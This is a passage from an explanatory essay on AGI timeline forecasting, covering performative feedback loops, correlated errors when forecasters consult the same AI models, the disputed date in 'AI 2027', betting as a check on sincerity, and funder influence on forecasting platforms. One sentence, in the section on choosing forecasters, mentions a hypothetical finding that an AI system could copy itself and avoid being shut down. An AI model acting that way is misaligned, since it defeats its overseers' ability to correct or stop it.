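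The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments did this because of the group's warnings, forecasts of an earlier arrival would turn out wrong, and the group would presumably welcome that outcome.

These estimates include only the effect of caution. An early date might also persuade investors to pay for more computing power, which could cancel some or all of the delay. Even the sign of g for the outcome loop is therefore uncertain.

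### When forecasters consult the same AI models

Forecasters who ask the same AI model can make the same mistake without reading each other's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether this had happened on Metaculus. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes/no questions that had already resolved, and compared their errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the usual formula, three forecasters with that correlation provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

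That correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be comparable.

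All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In a smaller sample of technology questions, the average overestimate was 25 points. If the same bias applied to questions about whether AGI will arrive by a given year, forecasters who copied these models would predict too early a date.

To test whether forecasters were copying language models, Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. He compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The predictions had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that for every ten points between the crowd and the models, the crowd had moved 0.23 points towards the models. The 95% range ran from −0.27 to 0.73,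 which includes zero, so the study did not detect copying.

Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. The test also covers barely two months after ChatGPT's launch, and it uses answers from models released later, which forecasters at the time could not have consulted.

Spiro also found that the crowd and the models overestimated similar topics before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. He suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. The correlation fell to −0.28 after the release, but with five categories and only 60 later questions, the drop could easily be chance.

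Forecasters may be much more tempted to copy AI systems now. The Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than any of Spiro's models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of them. Newer AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, so following one can improve a forecast. But if thousands of people follow the same system, its error about AGI could look like a consensus.

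### Why g is hard to measure

There is no well-known estimate of g for AGI forecasts. A major new AI system can change the forecast, how much companies invest and how much donors give in the same month. If investment rises after the forecast date moves earlier, the forecast may have caused the rise, or investors and forecasters may both have been responding to the same system.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this is a general problem. When the available evidence completely determines the forecast, past data can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the evidence. Some randomness in the forecasts solves this, because two similar cases can then get different forecasts.

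*On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2022) studied the effects of growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some of the officials who lead the IMF's work on individual countries are more optimistic than others, and chance plays a part in who gets which country. Using this variation, the paper found that overly optimistic growth forecasts led to economic contractions a few years later, apparently because countries took on too much debt.

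AGI arrives only once for the whole world, so there is no comparable set of countries to study. But researchers could still measure parts of g. They could make random trades in a Manifold AGI market, as Rasooly and Rozzi did in other markets, to test whether forecasters elsewhere copy a meaningless change. Metaculus could check for the membership loop by recalculating its median each year using only people who were already forecasting the year before.

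### Conditional forecasts

One remedy for the outcome loop is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures for several levels of emissions. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends the same for AI, and suggests that some disagreements about AI risk arise because people silently assume different responses from governments and companies.

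*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents one. A forecast above 50% leads the government to prevent the outbreak, while a forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so both forecasts are wrong. The 1954 result doesn't apply here, because the government's response jumps at 50%. But the conditional forecast "a large outbreak without distancing, and none with it" is correct whatever the government does.

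A platform could ask forecasters for two AGI dates, one if governments require a waiting period and one if they don't. This works only if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. If an early date also attracts investment, the forecast can still change when AGI arrives in either case. The platform would then have to specify the level of investment too, and each added condition multiplies the number of forecasts it needs.

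Conditional forecasts don't guarantee honesty either. As in decision markets, a forecaster can gain by lying about an option that nobody then takes. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on one road to send drivers to another, where traffic is easier to predict. If governments require a waiting period, nobody will learn when AGI would have arrived without one, so nobody could expose a false forecast for that case.

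Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this problem in general. One of their alternatives estimates how far forecasts were from the real probabilities, but it needs at least two observed outcomes for each response, and there will be only one for AGI. Another rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, which is difficult when a good decision means avoiding a catastrophe.

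Even perfect conditional forecasts would not remove the membership, citation and incentive loops. For example, if grants had filled a platform with people who expect AGI soon, its forecast dates for AGI would probably be earlier both with a waiting period and without one.

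## Advocacy-motivated forecasting and the disputed cases

People who think a published AGI date is wrong often suspect that its author chose it to influence others. A White House adviser has accused safety groups of manufacturing public distrust of AI, and a critic of the AI companies has described an early AGI date as marketing for them. These accusations often fail to distinguish between several different things, most of which involve no dishonesty.

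Advocacy-motivated forecasting means stating or promoting a forecast that differs from what one believes, partly to influence what others do. For example, a researcher might expect AGI in 2038 but tell a funder 2031 because an earlier date will bring in grants. The term doesn't cover a researcher who expects AGI in 2031 and asks for grants for that reason, even if the date turns out to be wrong.

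A published date can be slanted even when every forecaster is honest. One cause, as in the membership loop, is who becomes a forecaster. In 2021, Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, had a median AGI date of 2060 and assumed that people interested in AI safety leaned towards short timelines. By mid-2024, his median had fallen to 2035. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he attributes this partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Forecasters can also slant the date by reading the question carelessly and answering a different one.

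People can also choose which of several true numbers to publicise. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 46% later or never, with no later year above 10%. They can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year, that AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2029, or that there is a 46% chance of no AGI before 2030. Someone who wants urgent action might prefer to quote 2027, and a listener who mistakes that for the median year, which is 2029, will place the median two years too early.

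### Checks on sincerity

The most direct check is to compare a person's public forecast with their private one. Emails, internal plans or statements made before the person had a reason to exaggerate could reveal a difference, but outsiders seldom see them.

Another check is to offer the person a bet. Suppose someone says there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 but believes the chance is 10%. They would expect to lose $800 on average from an even bet of $1,000 on AGI by then, so they have a good reason to refuse. Honest people also refuse bets, perhaps because they don't want to tie up money for years or expect money to matter little after AGI.

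The way people revise their forecasts also provides some evidence of whether they are sincere. Someone promoting an early date for effect should welcome signs that AGI is near and resist signs that it is further off. An honest forecaster should sometimes move the date later, even when that is embarrassing. But honest people can be stubborn, and a shrewd advocate may concede a little to look fair. Of the three checks, only a mismatch between someone's public and private forecasts would come close to proving that they misreported their views.

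### The date in *AI 2027*

The most disputed case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. In the scenario, AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

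None of *AI 2027*'s authors had a median of 2027. They explained in the first footnote that the story showed something like their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. They later moved this explanation to the foreword and added that the medians had ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One forum reader asked why they hadn't picked 2029 or 2030, and found the appeal to a "most likely year" a little disingenuous.

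Scott Alexander wrote at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. Lifland, who posts as elifland, says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing and that the scenario was meant to represent his view. By the time Kokotajlo moved to 2028, the draft was nearly final. Lifland also thinks he himself gave some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he isn't sure this was decisive. He says that how well the date would spread was not an explicit consideration.

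In a separate discussion about the title, Kokotajlo argued for a while for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, but his colleagues persuaded him that it should be short and include "27". Yudkowsky thought the title they chose sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. The forum reader would have preferred a year between 2028 and 2030 to keep the scenario relevant for longer, but that would also have meant choosing a date for its effect on readers.

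Scenarios like AI 2027 tend to have events happen too early if their writers choose the most likely next event at each step. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 20% chance of finishing three months late. Each step will most likely finish on time, but the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the most likely total delay is six months. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to depict what it thought most likely for the timeline and the other main events, but had to fill in details that were individually improbable. He recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs end up with.

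I think the authors chose which of their genuine estimates to put in the title partly with the audience in mind. They disclosed from the start that their medians were later than 2027, but many readers missed this. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers had exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved by comparing the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. The change from 2027 to Kokotajlo's new date of December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

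### Titotal's critique

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model behind the scenario's date and concluded that it was "pretty bad". The model predicts when AI will be able to do an AI company's coding, partly by extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

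T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / 0.1 = 10T

If the length of tasks AI can complete takes five months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI can complete tasks of unlimited length after 50 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time, it needs only 25 months. The date therefore depends heavily on this percentage, which the existing data barely constrain. Titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, and their dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

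Lifland had given this kind of accelerating growth a 45% chance. He defends it by arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. He also thinks a forecaster should estimate important factors even with little data. But he accepted several of titotal's points, including that a graph the team had shared on social media did not closely represent the model's typical results. He paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes and wrote that the communication problems "arose from lack of polish rather than malice".

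The original model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coders, depending on the method. A revised version gave 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland first replied that titotal's criticisms would not significantly change the team's overall median, but he later withdrew this claim. In July 2025 he moved his own AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

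Titotal complained that the authors had presented a weak model as rigorous research and that people were making life decisions based on it, but didn't accuse them of lying and thought their openness to criticism seemed genuine. One reader replied that the rigour hardly mattered, because the stakes were so high that almost any alarm that went viral was welcome. Promoting a forecast for that reason, without believing it, fits the definition of advocacy-motivated forecasting even if the forecast's authors are sincere.

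### How the authors revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has published its authors' past medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 (early in the year) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

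Kokotajlo had put his median for AGI at 2027 since December 2022, so he did not invent his short timeline for the scenario. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years because the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then. Both men moved their dates later during 2025, which made the scenario's title look worse.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and brought Lifland's forward by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human programmers.

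A calculation from August shows that Kokotajlo didn't simply pick the inputs that gave the earliest date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate how many times faster AI makes coding at AI companies. Call this u, and suppose that u − 1 doubles every D months until u reaches 20, Kokotajlo's estimate for an automated coder. The time needed is

D × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

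A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average u of 4, and the company's surveys, after an adjustment, implied a D of about 3.6 months. With those values, the automated coder would arrive in early 2027. Kokotajlo thought the employees probably overestimated the benefit, so he used a u of 2 and a D of 5 months and got May 2028. His overall median, which also drew on other methods, was November 2027.

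Lifland and colleagues also estimated in August that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In the story, human-level AI arrives in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. At 90% of that speed it would arrive after 30 months, in October 2027, and at 70% it would arrive in about June 2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. All the authors now expected AI that would make human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The authors put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028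 at 35% to 65%.

They published this with a call for an industry-wide pause, so a reader might suspect that they chose the date to support the call. But in August, even under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November, so METR's finding surprised them. They also reported an extrapolation that gave a later date, mid-2028.

Other people think they overreacted. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research at Anthropic doesn't show whether AI can learn fields where data is harder to collect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome, though he thinks many of them should have shortened their timelines months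 earlier. Both disagreements are about the evidence and don't depend on questioning anyone's motives.

The *AI 2027* website also invites people who disagree with a forecast to propose a bet, and offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The invitation is weaker evidence of sincerity than an actual bet, but together with the revisions it makes deliberate misreporting unlikely.

### Company leaders and investment

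The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats his earlier description of such scenarios as "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that both companies want people to believe AGI is imminent so they can raise enormous sums, and that the scenario helps them do so.

Even if Marcus is right about who benefits, the scenario may still reflect what its authors believed. They wrote that they had no desire to hype AI, and they have since asked for a pause that would cost the companies money. The project did have one financial link to Anthropic. Jonas Vollmer, a team member who isn't listed as an author of the scenario, worked at a venture firm that had invested early in the company.

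Company leaders have a much more direct interest. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Predicting an early date can help a company raise money for data centres and recruit staff. It can also bring unwelcome attention from regulators, so a leader who cares only about the company might not always want the earliest date.

Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 is the most testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out what would count as the prediction coming true. Its author expects it to be clearly wrong by mid-2027, and also notes that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others are weaker. This makes it hard to hold the company to the prediction, whatever its leaders believe.

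The same post predicted that AI would make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. Progress has been faster than that. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as showing that AI was already making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, which they consider a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. METR had access to the company's internal data, and no outsider has come closer to checking its public claims against private ones. Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. That suggests the companies have been honest about current progress, but it doesn't show what their leaders privately expect for AGI.

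### Sceptics who oppose regulation

Forecasts that AGI is far away, or will arrive gradually, are useful to people who oppose new rules for AI. In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading AI would improve itself and leave the others behind. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quotes, he wrote that the top models instead had similar abilities, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised.

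Sacks had an obvious interest in this conclusion. He had invested in technology companies, and the administration he worked for favoured deregulating AI. In January, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. But his post gave no AGI date that could be compared with a private forecast, and it allowed for changing his mind, saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

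His argument has a weakness whatever his motives were. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario he was rejecting, predicted gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026 and a take-off only in 2027. Close competition between companies in August 2025 was compatible with that prediction, and was evidence only against people who had expected a take-off by then.

Sacks has also accused the other side of bad faith. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", backed by $1 billion from donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, had manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors. Funding on this scale could affect which forecasts the public hears about, but it doesn't show that forecasters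 disbelieve their own forecasts.

### Markets on human extinction

Betting fails as a check on sincerity when the event would kill the bettors. Take a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by the end of 2029, and suppose it costs q dollars. A buyer who turns out to be right can't collect, and one who turns out to be wrong loses q. If the chance of extinction is p, the buyer's expected result is

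−(1 − p)q

Buying is a loss at any price unless extinction is certain. A seller gains the price, q, in every outcome where anyone is alive to be paid. People who care only about money should therefore all want to sell, even if they think extinction is likely.

Selling may not push the price to zero, however, because a seller has to lock up 1 − q dollars until the market closes. If the money could earn interest at a rate r elsewhere for T years, selling is worthwhile only when

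q > 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

With interest at 4% for three years, any "yes" price below about 11% could persist, whether traders believed the chance of extinction was zero or 50%. In a play-money market, users might also buy "yes" to express a worry, because they have no real money at stake.

A better arrangement is for the sceptic to pay first and the other person to pay back more if the world survives. Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, and it runs until 2030. But suppose a sceptic offers $1,000 now for $2,000 in three years. Borrowing $1,000 from a bank at 8% a year would mean repaying only about $1,260, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Someone who expects extinction should therefore prefer the bank loan, so refusing the bet reveals little about what they believe.

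In a discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The commenter accepted that the bet wouldn't suit people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, and that banks might offer better terms. The commenter suggested that, if banks did, people should borrow from them until further loans stop being worthwhile and then take the bet. Bets on earlier milestones, such as a test score or a company's revenue, are a better check on sincerity because they pay out while money still matters.

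### Careless forecasts and leaked ones

Some critics complain that Metaculus users forecast how close AGI feels and ignore the written criteria. One forum commenter thought the forecast dates at the time were too early for anyone who had read the criteria. In the weak question's typed conversation, an AI could fail by refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon, because the refusal would reveal that it is an AI. The same question limits how many SAT papers the AI may have trained on, but companies rarely disclose their training data.

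If the complaint is right, these forecasters are careless but may still be sincere. Their carelessness could also make their dates too late. For example, someone who imagines an AI that can replace every office worker may give a later date than the tests warrant, because passing a few short tests is easier than doing a job.

Metaculus could measure the problem by asking the same people about each condition separately. If they gave the four conditions chances of 90%, 85%, 80% and 40% by a certain year, the chance of meeting all four could be no higher than 40%. If they gave the whole question 60% for that year, they would not be forecasting the question as written.

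In another case, traders moved a price because they knew something the public did not. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement, signed by Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ten days before publication, a Manifold user who knew about the statement created a market on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May.

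Other users quickly bid the price down to 10%. People with inside information then bought "yes", and the center, fearing that an early leak would spoil the launch, asked the market's creator to delete the market. Manifold declined to delete it, and attempts to hide comments only attracted more attention. A successful trader named Jack worked out from the others' trades that a statement was coming, but put the chance of publication by the end of May at only 55%. Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, waited until it appeared online and then bought "yes", raising the price from 59% to 92%.

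This was mainly a leak, because the insiders' purchases made the price more accurate. Gaming a forecast means moving it for some reason other than accuracy. But for a few days, insiders also kept the price below what they knew to be right. Some agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep collecting cheap shares, and insiders posted jokes to make the trading look meaningless. They may have wanted a profit or been trying to protect the launch.

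### What a motive is worth as evidence

Almost anybody who forecasts AGI has a motive a critic could point to. Safety researchers need grants, company leaders need investors, and opponents of regulation need reasons for delay. The same person can have opposite motives. A company leader might exaggerate AI's dangers to make the product seem powerful, or play them down to avoid new laws. A forum commenter discussing why experts and superforecasters disagree objected that explanations based on motive explain very little if they work equally well in the opposite direction.

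A motive does still affect how much a statement should count. Suppose honest leaders would say "AGI by 2030" 80% of the time if it were going to happen and 20% of the time if it weren't. Their statement is then four times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2030, which makes it fairly strong evidence. Now suppose a share d of leaders would say it whatever they believed. The ratio becomes

(d + 0.8(1 − d)) / (d + 0.2(1 − d))

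If half the leaders are like this, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. If all of them are, it falls to 1, and the statement carries no information. The ratio never falls below 1, so suspicion can justify ignoring a short timeline but not believing in a long one. The same applies to a sceptic's late date. A funder who distrusts both would have to look at the arguments and each group's past accuracy.

### The accuracy record

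Todd found that most groups underestimated recent AI progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. The table gives some of the forecasts he checked in October 2026. Those labelled "Todd" are his own, and he had expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
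| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

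Company leaders were the main exception, and were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Their error suited their interests, but it was much smaller than that of forecasters with no obvious stake. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

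Most forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, the opposite of what we would expect if people had generally been pushing forecasts towards early dates. Superforecasters, whose reputations depend on accuracy, predicted slower progress than the experts, many of whom work in AI and might gain from excitement about it. Even if the experts exaggerated, they still underestimated progress.

The record can't clear any particular forecast, though. The error in a published date has two parts:

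published date − true date = (published date − real belief) + (real belief − true date)

If a forecaster expects AGI three years later than it actually arrives, but publishes a date one year earlier than they expect, the published date is still two years too late. The forecaster would appear too cautious in the record, even though they misreported their belief.

Test scores and revenue are also different from AGI. Someone can expect slow progress on tests and still expect AGI soon, or think high scores are weak evidence of ability to do real work. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. This suggests their AGI dates reflected a general view of progress. Some forecasters in that exercise overestimated the scores, so the errors haven't all been in one direction.

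There appears to be no proven case of someone gaming an AGI forecast to move funding. Proof would require evidence that a person published a date they didn't believe and did so for the money. Showing that it worked would also require evidence that a funder changed its grants as a result. In the cases above, nobody has produced a private forecast that contradicts the public one. That is only weak reassurance, because a person who quietly moved their date by a year or two would probably leave no trace.

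## Funders who pay for the forecasts they rely on

Sponsor dependence occurs when an organisation that uses forecasts also pays the people who produce them. Coefficient Giving, for example, has given grants to both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

A forecaster who wants another grant might slant an answer to please the funder. A funder can also affect the results by choosing which questions to pay for and who answers them, even if every forecaster is honest.

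### The grants

The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, made three grants for Metaculus's platform: $5.5 million, $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024. It said that it and its grantees would be among those to benefit from the $5.5 million grant. It also paid Metaculus $100,000 for work on forecasting the future of machine learning.

The Forecasting Research Institute received more, about $18 million in total. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million awarded in December 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.08 million awarded in February 2025, each spread over three years. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.) The rest came in smaller awards. One of these, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations*, was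 $358,850 for forecasting the results of tests meant to warn that an AI system has become dangerous.

### Choosing the questions

Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $1.07 million over two years for a panel of AI experts, probably the one that became LEAP. It has published two descriptions of the grant. In *Forecasting Research Initiative — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, which seems to be the earlier one, the experts are to forecast "potentially harmful AI capabilities" and technical milestones. In *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, they are to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. The funder would have learned much less about the economy from the first set of forecasts, even if the same experts had answered just as honestly.

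A crowd of forecasters can look biased or unbiased depending on which questions a funder asks. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not clearly biased towards faster or slower progress. However, forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on standard tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A funder that had asked about only one of these topics would have found that forecasters expected too little progress or too much, depending on the topic.

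Prieto, writing for the funder, doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. One group was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also not very good. Their average score was 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus, where spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores 0.

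### Choosing the forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used funding from Open Philanthropy to bring together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, whom the researchers found through referrals from Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community.

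Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
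| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century, but their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. Their forecasts of catastrophe converged slightly, but the debate caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

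The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this happened would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

If people this far apart hardly move after two months of argument, the average of a mixed panel depends mostly on how many of each kind the organisers recruit. Giving the two final medians equal weight produces about 10%. Two concerned participants for every sceptic would make it about 13%, and three sceptics for every concerned participant about 5%. (Averaging medians is crude, but the pattern would be the same with the individual forecasts.)

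The referrals probably did no harm in this study, because the researchers wanted a worried group and disclosed how they had found it. Anyone who quoted the 20% as the opinion of AI experts in general would be misusing it. The Future Fund had tried to avoid this kind of problem by letting an outside company choose its prize jury.

### Whether the money bought answers

The sceptics' results are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money bought alarming forecasts. They spent about 80 hours on a project it funded and raised their median forecast by 0.02 percentage points. The institute's 2022 tournament and LEAP also produced late dates for AGI, and Open Philanthropy gave the tournament a prize. A forecaster who wanted to please the funder would also have had trouble guessing what to say, because the judges of its own essay contest disagreed widely.

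Recruitment could still have influenced these results in the opposite direction. In the discussion under mabramov's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), one commenter asked why the superforecasters Open Philanthropy paid for had been so wrong about AI. For instance, they had underestimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter thought that hiring had somehow selected superforecasters without any detailed understanding of AI, and worried that biased people can get "superforecasts" that match their biases. Another forecaster replied that the professionals Metaculus hires, some of whom have been directly involved in AI, expect much faster progress. So a funder could get an earlier or later date by choosing which group to pay.

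Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, writes in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that he was somewhat surprised by how few experts predict the kind of transformation that AI company leaders and safety researchers talk about. The institute plans to collect more forecasts from people who do predict it. Adding these people to LEAP's main panel could move the median date earlier, as in the membership loop. Reporting them as a separate group would avoid this and suit Rosenberg's purpose of finding out which school of thought forecasts better.

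### Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute

Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre is also president and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's *Anthony Aguirre* page. The institute funds AI safety research and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In an interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said he had started Metaculus and the institute at the same time, partly so that Metaculus could help the institute plan. He still counted Metaculus among his roles and still wanted companies to pause the development of AGI.

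There is no sign that Aguirre has used his position to get an early AGI date, although someone campaigning for a pause might welcome one. The date comes from a large crowd of forecasters, and Barnett wrote the tests for the general question. That question's median moved later during 2025, while the institute favoured a pause.

### An estimate from outside

Frontier Watch tries to avoid a different dependence, on AI companies. Its publisher, Q16 PBC, argues that the people with the largest financial stake in an early date are the worst placed to announce one. Q16 combines measurements of AI's abilities with expert judgement into a "Singularity Index" between 0 and 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence. The index is supposed to show how far AI has progressed towards that threshold.

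Q16 has no AI model of its own to promote, but it sells the analysis behind its index, whose basic reading is free. The company discloses this and says its incentive is to be accurate. However, the index predicts no date, and Q16 admits that it has no crisp definition of the threshold. No later event could show that a reading of 0.6 should have been 0.5, so customers have no good way to reward accuracy. A business that sells monitoring of AI companies also gains when people find AI's progress alarming.

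The choice of experts matters here too, and Q16 calls it "the live problem". The first pool was small, and the company invited more experts through a forum where many readers already worry about AI, so the group may not be representative even if it is independent of the AI companies.

Paying clients can also support forecasters. A member of the Swift Centre, which advises organisations on forecasting, says in the discussion of mabramov's post that most of the Centre's earnings come from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. This makes the Centre directly dependent on its sponsors, but a client who will lose money by acting on a bad forecast has a strong reason to want a good one.

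### The end of the Forecasting Fund

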